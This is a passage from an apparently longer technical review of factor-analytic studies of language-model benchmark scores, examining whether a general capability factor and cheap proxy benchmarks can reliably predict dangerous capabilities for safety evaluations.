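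Nine of the twelve tests took their questions from one benchmark, MMLU, and some of them correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. A strong general factor is unsurprising in such a set, and Ilić and Gignac accept that the similarity of the tests may have inflated it.

### From training compute to task scores

Ruan and colleagues had the more practical aim of making scaling laws less expensive to fit. A scaling law is a formula that relates the resources used to train a model to its performance. Developers usually fit one by training the same kind of model at several sizes, which is expensive. Observational scaling laws instead use models that other people have already trained and released.

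Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is the resource that matters most. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the pieces of words that make up the training text. The 77 models in the sample came from 21 families and were all base models, which have not had instruction training. The largest used about 48,000 times as much compute as the smallest.

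Three equations link compute to performance. Ruan and colleagues state them for error rates. For accuracy, they are:

*S*ₘ ≈ *θ*_f log *C*ₘ + *ν*_f

*B*ᵢₘ ≈ *γ*ᵢ · *S*ₘ

logit(*Y*ₘ) ≈ *β* · *S*ₘ + *α*

In the first equation, *C*ₘ is the training compute of model *m*, and *S*ₘ is its capability vector, a short list with one number for each capability. For the model's family *f*, the efficiency *θ*_f is how much each capability rises when compute increases, and *ν*_f is each capability's starting level. The second equation gives the model's score on an easy-to-run benchmark *i* as a weighted sum of its capabilities, where the weights *γ*ᵢ serve as loadings. In the third equation, *Y*ₘ is the model's accuracy on some harder task. The logit, log[*Y*/(1 − *Y*)], turns the straight line into an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 100 percent.

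The method does not require knowing a model's training compute. Ruan and colleagues calculated the capability vectors by principal component analysis of eight inexpensive benchmarks and fitted the third equation to models that also had results on the harder task. They could therefore include models such as GPT-4, whose developer has not disclosed its training compute.

The first component explained nearly 80 percent of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97 percent. Ruan and colleagues call the first component general capability because all the benchmarks contribute to it. The second gives most weight to mathematics and coding, and they call it reasoning. They call the third programming. Within each model family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, which explained more than 90 percent of its variance. This close fit is weaker evidence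 than it may seem, because many families have only three to five models and a line easily fits so few points.

Two features of the analysis make the 80 percent hard to compare with later figures. First, Ruan and colleagues subtracted each benchmark's mean but did not divide by its standard deviation, so benchmarks with widely spread scores count for more. Second, many of the models were very weak. More than thirty of the 77 scored within five points of 25 percent on MMLU, the score expected from guessing. Including a wide range of ability strengthens the general factor, so range restriction alone could explain a smaller first component in a later study of capable models.

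### Predicting GPT-4 from weaker models

The result most relevant to proxies concerns agentic tasks, such as operating a computer. Ruan and colleagues took the scores of fewer than thirty instruction-trained models on two collections of such tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. On each, they set aside the top 10 percent of models (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard) and fitted the formula to the rest. The formula accurately predicted the scores of the models set aside, even though they were more than ten percentage points ahead of the models used for fitting.

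The AgentBench formula, written in terms of the original benchmarks, gives a weight of 2.63 to HumanEval, a short programming test, 2.34 to MMLU, and no more than 0.82 to any other benchmark. Two tests that are easy to run therefore contributed most to predicting scores on one that is harder to run, for models stronger than any used in the fit. A safety evaluator would like to predict performance on a laboratory task in the same way.

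But one or two held-out models are a small test. Ruan and colleagues also ran a harder test on AgentBench, fitting the formula to 80 percent of the models and predicting the rest. This time the formula somewhat underestimated the stronger models, which is the dangerous direction of error for an inability argument.

The method also shows that changing the prompt can change a benchmark's loadings, even when the questions and models stay the same. Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula twice to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The first time, the models answered directly. The second time, worked examples in the prompt led them to write out their steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting.

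| Component | Weight with direct answers | Weight with chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | 2.69 | 2.56 |
| Reasoning | 1.55 | 4.64 |
| Programming | −0.36 | 4.21 |

The weight on general capability barely changed, while the weight on reasoning tripled. If an evaluator validates a proxy on models' direct answers and later lets them reason before answering, the old formula may no longer apply, even though the questions are the same.

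Harm-relevant tasks are expensive to run, so the number of models an evaluator has to test also matters. Ruan and colleagues looked for small groups of model families that would keep the expected prediction error low. Twelve well-chosen models gave nearly the same GSM8K forecasts as the full set of 47, while random selections did much worse, even with more models. The best groups mixed strong and weak models and included some specialised in code. An evaluator who can afford only a dozen laboratory trials should therefore probably test different kinds of models.

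### What the equations assume about model families

Only *θ* and *ν* have the subscript *f*. The equations therefore allow families to differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capabilities, but assume that a given set of capabilities produces the same scores in every family. This is measurement invariance across families, because the loadings (*γ* and *β*) and the intercept (*α*) are the same for every family.

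The assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because *θ*_f contains a separate efficiency for each capability. CodeLlama is a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained further on code. In the 7-billion-parameter models, this training raised the HumanEval score from 12.8 to 33.5 percent and lowered the MMLU score from 43.8 to 31.1 percent. The equations can describe both changes, since programming is one of the three components. They fail when training changes a score without changing the capabilities behind it, which can happen when test questions leak into the training data or hazardous texts are removed from it. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their equations ignore leaks. The equations also fail when training produces a capability that none of the eight benchmarks measures, because that capability would be missing from *S*. Training on long tasks with many steps might produce one.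 A family trained to use a particular search tool may also need its own *α* on tasks where the tool helps.

Training a small model on text written by larger ones is a less clear case. Microsoft's Phi models learned largely from such text. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, scored 57.9 percent on MMLU but only 52.7 percent on XWinograd, a multilingual test on which guessing gives 50 percent. Google's Gemma 2B scored lower on MMLU (41.8 percent) but much higher on XWinograd (70.9 percent). If a proxy and a dangerous task differed as these two benchmarks do, an evaluator who relied on the general factor would misjudge Phi-2. Ruan and colleagues found that Phi gained more capability from its compute than other families, though their estimate leaves out the compute used to write its training text.

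### Predictions for later models

Formulas fitted to existing models can look more accurate than they are, because researchers choose among many ways of fitting them. To guard against this, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them four months later. The check covered 20 newer base models from eight families, all released by September 1, 2024. They included Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 405B, which was one of the most capable open models at the time.

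The predictions worked well on four tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent" because ability at them seemed to appear suddenly at a certain scale. Two of these tasks were arithmetic, one was unscrambling words, and one was answering questions in Persian. On GSM8K, the predictions were reasonably accurate with chain-of-thought prompting and somewhat inaccurate with direct answers. In both cases they were more accurate than predictions from training compute.

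This is good evidence that the formulas were not merely fitted to the quirks of the first 77 models, but weaker evidence about proxies for dangerous capabilities. The check left out the agent formulas, and all the new models were base models built much like the old ones. It also ended eleven days before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available model trained to reason at length, so it could not show whether the formulas would hold for models trained that way.

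### Size or ability

Kearns argues that the main factor in all these studies may just be model size. When an analysis includes only test scores, the first factor captures whatever makes most scores rise together, and in language models size does that. Psychologists could safely ignore this problem when they developed factor analysis because people have nothing like a parameter count. If Kearns is right, calling the factor "general ability" would mistake model size, which is a design choice, for a capability.

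As an alternative, Kearns proposes the structured capabilities model, which has a separate place for size:

*f* = *w* log *n* + *ε*

*x*′ = *Lf* + *e*

Here *n* is the number of parameters, *w* is how strongly each capability depends on it, and *ε* is the part of a model's capability that its size does not predict. The second equation is ordinary factor analysis, applied to scores that Kearns transformed to allow for guessing and to straighten the S-shaped curve. Size can affect a score only through the capabilities. Observational scaling laws use principal components, so they lack the error term *e*, and a quirk of one benchmark can distort the capability estimates.

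Kearns presents this as the first model to extract interpretable and generalisable capabilities from a large set of benchmark results. In *Sloth*, Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) had already combined size with hidden skills, though without a separate error term for each benchmark. They made each skill depend on the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and the product of their logarithms, and gave each model family its own efficiency at each skill. They treated the base and instruction-trained versions of a model as two families because later training can change those efficiencies. Like Ruan and colleagues, they assumed that all families share the same loadings.

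#### How well the model fits

Kearns used 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles. The tasks are all multiple-choice and include detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. Parallel analysis suggested five factors. The table compares the structured model with a factor analysis that leaves out model size and uses the same transformed scores.

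| Measure of fit | Without size | With size | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | 0.984 | 0.978 | higher |
| RMSEA | 0.062 | 0.068 | lower |
| SRMR | 0.011 | 0.014 | lower |
| AIC | 222,038 | 218,743 | lower |
| BIC | 222,703 | 219,439 | lower |

The first three measures indicate how closely a model reproduces the observed correlations, and the version without size does slightly better on them. Kearns relies on AIC and BIC, which weigh how probable a model makes the data against how many quantities it has to estimate. Both favour the version with size. This shows that parameter counts carry useful information about scores, which few would doubt, but a general ability could also exist.

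The main evidence against a general ability is that the factors changed when the analysis included model size. An ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 percent of the shared variance. In the structured model, which included size, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was illusory.

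However, this comparison changes two things, because the structured model also uses transformed scores. Kearns also fitted a version with the transformation but without size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 percent. The dominant factor therefore split because of the transformation, and adding size made almost no difference. All three large factors also rise with size, and the model allows factors to correlate, so there could still be a general factor underlying them.

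Other results in the thesis suggest that size is a large part of the main factor, but not all of it. Parameter count explained 47 percent of the variance in that factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from every task, most of what the tasks had in common remained. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62 to 49 percent of the total variance across the 19 tasks.

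Some of the remainder may still reflect scale in a broader sense, because models with the same number of parameters may have been trained on very different amounts of text. Kearns did not include the number of training tokens, and so cannot separate ability from the amount of training.

#### Predictions on held-out tasks

Kearns also compared how well three methods predict scores on a held-out task. For each of the 19 tasks in turn, the first two methods estimated capabilities from the other 18. A regression, fitted to the 80 percent of models that scored lowest on the held-out task, then used these capabilities to predict the scores of the top 20 percent. The third method used only the number of parameters. The errors below are mean squared errors on the transformed scale, averaged over the tasks.

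| Method | Error on the weaker 80 percent | Error on the best 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Principal components, as in observational scaling laws | 0.91 | 1.47 |
| Parameter count alone | 1.70 | 3.56 |

The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks for the best models, but the difference could easily be chance. Kearns reports a *p*-value of 0.64, from a test that treats the two sets of errors as unrelated. Comparing the errors task by task is more sensitive and gives about 0.18, which is still weak evidence. One task, on working out when an event could have happened, accounts for 70 percent of the gap in average error. Without it, the average error is 0.89 for the structured model and 0.99 for principal components.

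The poor result for parameter count is more informative. If the first principal component reflected only model size, parameter count should predict almost as well as the principal components, but its error is more than twice as large.

Ruan and colleagues found that compute explained more than 90 percent of the first component within a family, while Kearns found that size explained less than half of the dominant factor across thousands of models from many developers. The first observational equation predicts both results. Models in one family share a training recipe and differ mostly in scale, so scale explains nearly all the variation among them. Models from different families also differ in efficiency, which parameter count does not measure. The main factor is best understood as a mixture of scale and training recipe, in proportions that depend on which models are in the sample.

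### When small models catch up with older large ones

The mixture matters because developers keep making small models more capable. The table shows two pairs from the data that Ruan and colleagues collected. Compute is in units of 10²¹ operations, and the last three columns are percentages.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Compute | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
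| Llama 2 70B | 70 | 2.0 | 840 | 69.8 | 87.3 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 | 15.0 | 720 | 66.5 | 82.0 | 38.4 |
| BLOOM | 176 | 0.37 | 387 | 30.9 | 76.4 | 12.2 |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 23 | 57.9 | 74.9 | 49.4 |

Llama 3 8B has about a ninth of the parameters of Llama 2 70B and nearly the same MMLU score. Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, using almost as much compute as for the older model. A rule that exempted small models from safety testing would therefore miss Llama 3 8B, while a rule based on training compute would treat the two models alike. But a compute rule would fail on Phi-2 and BLOOM, because Phi-2 did far better on MMLU and HumanEval with about a seventeenth of the compute, not counting the compute used to write its training text.

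A proxy score avoids this problem only if it tracks the dangerous capability among models of the same size. In the invented example of the biology quiz and the laboratory task, the two scores correlated at 0.72 among older models. Suppose that the logarithm of size correlated at 0.80 with the quiz and at 0.75 with the laboratory task. The correlation that remains among models of equal size, called the partial correlation, is

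(0.72 − 0.80 × 0.75) / √[(1 − 0.80²)(1 − 0.75²)] = 0.30

The quiz would then explain only 9 percent of the differences in laboratory performance between models of the same size, compared with 52 percent across the whole sample. Most of its apparent accuracy would come from large models being better at both the quiz and the laboratory work. Once developers can raise quiz scores without making models larger, the old correlation is a poor guide to laboratory performance. The real effect may be milder, since three quarters of the average correlation between tasks in Kearns's data remained after controlling for size. But those tasks are all multiple-choice puzzles, which have much more in common with each other than a quiz has with laboratory work.

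The direction of the error depends on what the small model gained. If its developer trained it heavily on material like the quiz, the evaluator would overestimate the danger. The evaluator could also underestimate it. Llama 3 8B scored three points lower than Llama 2 70B on MMLU but more than eight points higher on HumanEval, the benchmark with the largest weight in the AgentBench formula. An evaluator who used a knowledge test such as MMLU as a proxy for agentic ability would rank the smaller model lower, probably wrongly.

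Before relying on a proxy, an evaluator can check whether it mostly measures scale. One way is to add the logarithm of model size, and of training tokens where the developer has disclosed them, to the regression that predicts harm-relevant results from proxy scores. If the proxy's coefficient shrinks towards zero, the proxy was mostly measuring scale. The check works only if the sample includes small models that score well and large ones that score badly, because otherwise size and score are too closely correlated for the regression to separate their effects. Many developers do not publish the size of their most capable models, so an outside evaluator would often have to run the check on open models and assume that the result also holds for those models.

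## Whether reasoning models weakened the general factor

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, and other developers soon trained their own models to reason at length before answering. Such training might greatly improve a model's competition mathematics but barely improve its recall of facts. Scores on benchmarks that used to rise together would then become less correlated, and a proxy validated on older models could stop predicting dangerous capability.

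Krakauer studied models released between February 2019 and December 2025 and concluded that the general factor was strongest around early 2024, then weakened as models specialised. But the evidence for the decline comes from very few models, and much of the decline appears before the first reasoning models were released. Larger studies from 2026 still find one dominant factor.

### The decline within periods

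Principal component analysis needs a score for every model on every benchmark analysed, and most of Krakauer's 39 models lack some scores. Only 22 have results on all four of MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and MATH (a set of competition problems). Of those, 19 also have a result on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. Krakauer divided the 22 models into four periods, according to how developers were building models at the time, and analysed the four benchmarks separately for each period.

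The simplest diagnostic is the share of variance that the first component explains. Another is the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second, which measures how much variance the general factor explains relative to the next-largest component.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component | Ratio of first two eigenvalues | Second eigenvalue, reported | Second eigenvalue, corrected |
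|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2019 to Feb 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 3.8 | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| Mar 2023 to Mar 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 15 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Apr to Sep 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 7.6 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| From Sep 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 1.8 | 1.88 | 1.41 |

The reported eigenvalues are too large because Krakauer divided by the number of models, *N*, when standardising the scores and by *N* − 1 when calculating the correlations. This multiplies every eigenvalue by *N*/(*N* − 1), which matters only for small groups of models. The eigenvalues of four benchmarks should add up to 4, but with three models they add up to 6. The last column corrects this and matches Krakauer's appendix, which lists 0.24 and 0.42 for the two middle periods. After the correction, by Kaiser's rule, the first period no longer has a second factor, but the last period still does. The correction doesn't change the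 shares or ratios.

Four models are too few to establish a second factor. They yield at most three components, so random numbers in a table of this size give a first component that explains a little over 60 percent of the variance on average, and a second eigenvalue above 1 more than half the time. Krakauer accepts that the result for the last period is only descriptive, since parallel analysis is impossible with so few models. In the seven analyses where parallel analysis was possible, it never retained a second factor.

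Krakauer interprets the second component in the last period as contrasting "depth of search" (MATH and GPQA) with "breadth of recall" (the other benchmarks), but GPQA was not among the four benchmarks in that analysis.

The earlier fall, from 92 to 80 percent, involves more models, but reasoning models cannot have caused it because o1-preview belongs to the last period. Krakauer attributes it to other kinds of specialisation, such as extra training on code and architectures that use only part of the network for each token. Adding GPQA gives a similar fall, from 92 to 77 percent, with seven models in each period. Krakauer argues that general progress over time cannot explain this, because scores show hardly any time trend among models released within a few months of each other. But the second period lasted thirteen months, about twice as long as the third, so it has more of a time trend to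 inflate its first component.

Chance could also explain much of the fall. A drop from 92 to 77 percent corresponds to a fall in the average correlation from about 0.89 to 0.72. With seven models in each period, a gap at least that large for a single pair of benchmarks would arise by chance almost half the time. Averaging over ten pairs makes the estimate only slightly steadier, because all ten come from the same few models.

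Range restriction is another possible cause, since later models in the sample are closer together in ability. On Krakauer's scale, where the weakest of the 19 models scores 0 on the general factor and the strongest scores 100, the second period includes Llama 2 70B Chat at 0 and GPT-4 at 58. In the last period, o1-preview and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 both score 100. If all four benchmarks depended equally on one factor, with constant loadings and noise, shrinking the spread of ability to 55 percent of its original size would lower the average correlation from 0.90 to 0.73. Shrinking it to 29 percent of its original size would lower the correlation to 0.43.

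### Adding models one at a time

Krakauer also ran a cumulative analysis, adding models in order of release and recalculating the components each time. On the four benchmarks, the first component always explained more than 90 percent of the variance. Its share peaked at 95.5 percent around the release of Claude 3 Opus in early 2024 and ended at 93.3 percent, while the second component's share grew from 3.1 to 3.9 percent.

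This analysis tends to hide a late change, because every window still contains the weak early models. Analyzing each period separately tends to exaggerate a change, because the models within a period are close in ability. Removing the time trend is a compromise. On five benchmarks, it lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90 to 77 percent, but all ten correlations stayed positive, with an average of 0.71, and parallel analysis still kept only one factor. Krakauer notes that the share was also 77 percent in the third period, and takes the agreement to mean that the field is now at that level. But the detrended figure combines models from every period, so it cannot show whether or when the share declined.

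#### The change-point test

Krakauer applied a cumulative-sum test to the results of the cumulative analysis to find when the structure changed. The test subtracts the first component's average share over all steps from its share at each step and keeps a running total of the differences. The total stays near zero if the share varies at random, but if the share is high for one long stretch and low for another, the total drifts far from zero and turns back at the point of change. Krakauer compared the largest drift with those in 10,000 random reorderings of the sequence and found a change in early 2024 (*p* = 0.004). The same test on the ratio of the first two eigenvalues gave *p* < 0.001.

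These *p*-values are much too small. Each window contains all the models in the previous one plus one more, so the shares change gradually even when nothing important has happened. Reordering the shares removes this gradual pattern, which makes almost any real sequence look unusual by comparison. Krakauer acknowledges the problem. The change also came months before o1-preview, and the ratio mostly rose, from about 12 to 28, as models of GPT-4's generation entered the sample. It later peaked at 31 and ended at 24, twice its early value.

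#### The effective number of dimensions

Another diagnostic, the participation ratio, expresses all the eigenvalues as one number:

*d* = (Σ*λₖ*)² / Σ*λₖ*²

With five benchmarks, *d* ranges from 1, if one component explains all the variance, to 5, if all five components explain equal amounts. Krakauer reports that *d* rose from 1.3 to 1.9 as reasoning models entered the five-benchmark analysis.

The higher figure cannot be right if the first component explains 90 percent of the variance, as it does for all 19 models. The five components then explain 90.0, 6.6, 1.9, 0.9 and 0.6 percent, which gives

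*d* = 1 / (0.900² + 0.066² + 0.019² + 0.009² + 0.006²) = 1.23

An effective dimension of 1.9 would require the first component to explain at most about 71 percent of the variance. Krakauer's discussion section gives 1.23 for the full sample, so the 1.9 may date from before Krakauer added more GPQA scores. Between the second and third periods, *d* rose from 1.19 to 1.62, but this rise is another measure of the first component's fall from 92 to 77 percent, not independent evidence.

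The participation ratio can also rise without any change in how developers train models. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) calculates it for three families of public leaderboards. A single general factor dominates in the full set of models, but among the half with the highest average scores, the effective dimension is between 2.86 and 4.80. Dropping the weaker models is enough to reveal extra dimensions, so a sample that becomes stronger and more uniform over time could produce the pattern Krakauer found.

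### The rotation of the first component

A general factor can keep its strength while the balance between benchmarks changes. To measure this, Krakauer calculated the angle between the first component's weights before and after each new model:

cos *θ* = Σ*vᵢwᵢ*

where *vᵢ* and *wᵢ* are the old and new weights of benchmark *i*, and the squares of each list add up to one. In the five-benchmark analysis, the 6.4-degree rotation from adding DeepSeek V3 was the largest, and most other models rotated the component by one to three degrees. Krakauer calls this "the great rotation" and considers it the study's most consequential result, a sign that general ability means something different since the arrival of reasoning and tools.

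Krakauer's own check suggests that the 6.4-degree rotation mostly reflects one influential model in a small sample. Leaving out each of the 19 models in turn rotated the component by 1.9 degrees on average, but leaving out DeepSeek V3 rotated it by 5.6 degrees. DeepSeek V3 is an ordinary chat model, not a reasoning model. Leaving out DeepSeek R1, which DeepSeek built from the same base model and trained to reason, rotated the component by only 3.2 degrees. That was slightly less than the 3.4 degrees for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. If reasoning were the cause, R1 and o1-preview should have had the largest effects.

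Maimon and colleagues offer a rough comparison from their larger table. When they removed a random 30 percent of their 60 models, their eight factors rotated by less than 14 degrees, and they considered the factors stable. They measured the angle between sets of factors instead of single components, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but 6.4 degrees would fall within the range they considered stable.

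Krakauer also argues that the general factor has shifted from carrying out procedures towards knowledge, because tools now do the procedural work. The main evidence is an analysis that adds MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, in which HumanEval's weight on the first component is only 0.20, while MMLU, MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA have weights between 0.44 and 0.47. This would matter for proxies, since HumanEval had the largest weight in the formula that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used to predict agentic performance. But only nine models had all six scores, and they were probably too strong for HumanEval, a fairly easy benchmark, to separate them well. In the analysis of 19 models and five benchmarks, HumanEval's weight was 0.45, about the same as the others.

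### What remains after removing the general factor

As a last diagnostic, Krakauer subtracted the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as specialisation masked by the general factor, with models gaining one ability at the expense of another.

The negative average correlation comes almost entirely from the method. The first component gives all five benchmarks nearly equal weight, so removing it leaves each model with five scores that add up to about zero. A model that is above expectation on some benchmarks must therefore be below it on others. When five variables with equal variance always add up to zero, their average correlation is −1/4, regardless of what the models can do.

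The individual correlations are more informative, because some differ greatly from −0.25. MATH and GPQA correlated at +0.59, GSM8K and HumanEval at +0.53, and GSM8K and GPQA at −0.80. These values may reflect a weak contrast between hard reasoning problems and routine arithmetic and coding. The contrast is confined to the 10 percent of the variance that the general factor doesn't explain, and part of it was unstable. The correlation between MATH and GPQA fell from +0.92 in the second period to +0.13 in the third, with seven models in each.

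Krakauer repeated the analysis on four benchmarks to test whether the contrast persisted, and found that four of the six pairwise correlations kept the same sign from the second period to the third. All four were negative, and the method makes most correlations negative. The other two were each positive in only one period. With only two positive correlations across both periods, at least four pairs had to keep the same sign, so this result does not support a stable structure.

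### Larger studies from 2025 and 2026

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed a much larger sample of 156 models on ten benchmarks. They ran a factor analysis and used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. This left one factor, which explained 75 percent of the total variance. The benchmarks covered mathematics, coding and graduate-level science, and included two agentic tests: Terminal-Bench, where models work in a command line, and τ-bench, where they use software tools to serve simulated customers.

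All ten benchmarks loaded highly on the general factor, from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a science test. The agentic tests Terminal-Bench and τ-bench loaded at 0.83 and 0.82, so the general factor left about 30 and 33 percent of their variance unexplained, compared with 11 percent for GPQA Diamond. With these loadings, GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench should correlate at 0.943 × 0.834 = 0.79. GPQA Diamond scores would then explain about 62 percent of the variance in Terminal-Bench scores, which is useful for prediction but leaves considerable room for error.

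This result contradicts the idea that reasoning and agentic ability have broken up the general factor, but it does not test Krakauer's claim directly. Haznitrama and colleagues pooled models of very different ability, as Krakauer's cumulative analysis did, and did not compare earlier models with later ones. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.56 in Burnell, Hao and colleagues' study and 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's, both of which covered models older than o1-preview. The loadings that Haznitrama and colleagues report imply an average of about 0.75, and Zhu found 0.79 in data from July 2026. The models and benchmarks differ too much between studies for a precise comparison, but these figures show no sign of a general decline in the correlation.

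Zhu's loadings contain weak evidence of a second factor. The first component explained 79 percent of the variance, and parallel analysis kept only one factor, even after Zhu removed the effect of release date. When Zhu extracted three factors, the four benchmarks of professional and agentic work had an average loading of 0.72 on one of them, compared with 0.32 for the other eight benchmarks. This resembles the separate agentic factor in the worked example of the biology quiz. However, Zhu's factor was strongly correlated with another of the three (0.67), and its loadings were uncertain. The 95 percent interval for τ²-Bench, a later version of τ-bench, ran from 0.10 to 0.78.

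Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public results for 84 models, including 51 reasoning models, on 133 benchmarks. To choose the number of dimensions, they hid some of the scores and predicted them from the rest. Two dimensions gave the smallest error. In smaller tables with no missing scores, the first component explained 78 to 90 percent of the variance, and the first two together explained more than 90 percent.

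Zeng and Papailiopoulos's second component has long-document and coding tests at one end and web research and competition mathematics at the other, rather than ranking models by overall strength. CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known software vulnerabilities, is among the five benchmarks closest to the research and mathematics end. Two short programming tests, BigCodeBench and MBPP+, are among the five closest to the other end. A model could therefore do better on CyberGym than a modest score on short programming tests suggests. This is only a hint, because more than three quarters of the table is empty and they filled the gaps with predictions before calculating the components.

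The general factor can look weaker on other kinds of tests. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models tasks from cognitive psychology. The first component explained only 39 percent of the variance, and parallel analysis kept a second, with an eigenvalue of 2.22 against a cutoff of 1.82. When applied to only the 12 main measures, parallel analysis kept just one component. In the study by Haznitrama and colleagues, a visual puzzle test had a correlation of just 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but only ten models took it. The strength of the general factor depends partly on which benchmarks researchers choose, and harm-relevant tasks may not resemble those benchmarks.

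| Study | Models | Tests | Dimensions kept | How the study chose the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 1 | Parallel analysis |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 benchmarks | 1 | Parallel analysis |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 benchmarks | 2 | Prediction of hidden scores |
| *CogBattery* | 54 | Psychological tasks | 2 | Parallel analysis |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 benchmarks | 8 | Kaiser's rule and a variance target |

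The number of dimensions found evidently depends heavily on the method and the benchmarks. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) compares statistical models with one to twelve dimensions and selects four, but lets the four correlate, so there could still be a general factor above them. An evaluator who wants to know whether the structure has changed should therefore apply one method to the same benchmarks for both generations of language models, instead of comparing published dimension counts.

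A first component that explains a very high share of the variance can also be misleading. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports a share of 95 percent on 23 cybersecurity tasks, but from only ten models. The analysis also appears to have standardised each model's scores across tasks, instead of each task's scores across models. If so, the component would mainly reflect that the same tasks are difficult for all ten models, which would be little evidence of whether a model that is good at one task is good at the others.

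### What a 6.4-degree rotation would mean for a proxy

A rotation of 6.4 degrees would make almost no difference to an evaluator who uses the five benchmarks together as a proxy. Models' scores on the old and new components would correlate at more than 0.999. The congruence coefficient between the two lists of weights is the cosine of the angle, 0.994, and psychologists would normally treat factors this similar as identical.

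A proxy made of one benchmark could weaken more. In the worst case, the whole 6.4-degree rotation would come from a fall in that benchmark's loading, from about 0.95 to 0.73. If the harm-relevant task still loaded 0.8 on the general factor, the proxy would remain informative, but its correlation with the task would fall from 0.76 to 0.58, and the share of variance explained from 58 to 34 percent. With the danger threshold from the worked example, a model one standard deviation below average on the proxy would have a 2.5 percent chance of being dangerous, up from 0.3 percent. The rotation in that example was larger, at 12.5 degrees, because the quiz's loading fell from 0.9 to 0.5. If the 6.4 degrees were spread evenly over several benchmarks, each loading would change by only about 0.1.

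However, this rotation came from adding one model to a pool of older ones. If a whole generation resembled DeepSeek V3, a component estimated from that generation alone might differ much more from the old component. Two of the studies ran a more direct test with ordinary benchmarks, predicting new models' scores from those of older models.

Maimon and colleagues fitted their factors to 48 earlier models and used them to reconstruct the scores of up to 12 newer ones. The mean squared error was 0.10 for the earlier models and between 0.32 and 0.42 for the newer ones. In a separate test, the error on 20 held-out models was also about 0.10, so leaving the newer models out of the fit does not explain the increase. Maimon and colleagues conclude that newer models mostly vary along the existing factors, so evaluators can keep using those factors until the errors grow significantly. But an error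 three or four times as large is already significant when the factors are used to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Squared errors also have no sign, so they do not show whether the newer models did better or worse than predicted.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos got more reassuring results. For each of 27 new models, they predicted scores from five known ones and a table of only earlier models. The median error was 4.83 points, barely more than the 4.6 points for randomly hidden scores. But the median doesn't reflect the size of the largest errors, which matter most for safety. Their table also grew with each release, so it always included models released not long before the one they were predicting, whereas Maimon and colleagues used a single cutoff. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that predictions are more reliable when the table includes recent models. Keeping a table of public benchmark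 scores up to date takes little work, but keeping a safety proxy up to date also requires new results on the harm-relevant task.

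## Epoch's capability index and a second factor that follows the developer

Models can differ by developer as well as by generation. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, combines them into one score for general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This single dimension predicts most benchmark scores well, but Anthropic's Claude models tend to do better than predicted at software engineering, and several of them do worse at mathematics and at tasks involving images. An evaluator who calibrates a proxy on one developer's models could therefore be wrong about another's, even if the models are from the same generation.

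### How the index links benchmarks

Few models have results on every benchmark, because old models are rarely run on new tests and new models are rarely run on old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solve this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale:

score(*m*, *b*) = *σ*(*α*_b(*C*ₘ − *D*_b))

This is the curve from item response theory without a guessing rate, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Here *C*ₘ is the capability of model *m*, *D*_b and *α*_b are the difficulty and slope of benchmark *b*, and *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)). A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it.

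Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. Models with results on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to each other. An invented example with two benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.1, shows how.

| Model | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not run |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| New | not run | 73% |

On this curve, a score of 88 percent puts the middle model 20 points above A's difficulty, and 27 percent puts it 10 points below B's. B is therefore 30 points harder than A. The new model is 10 points above B and the old model is level with A, so the new model is 40 points more capable than the old one, although the two never took the same test.

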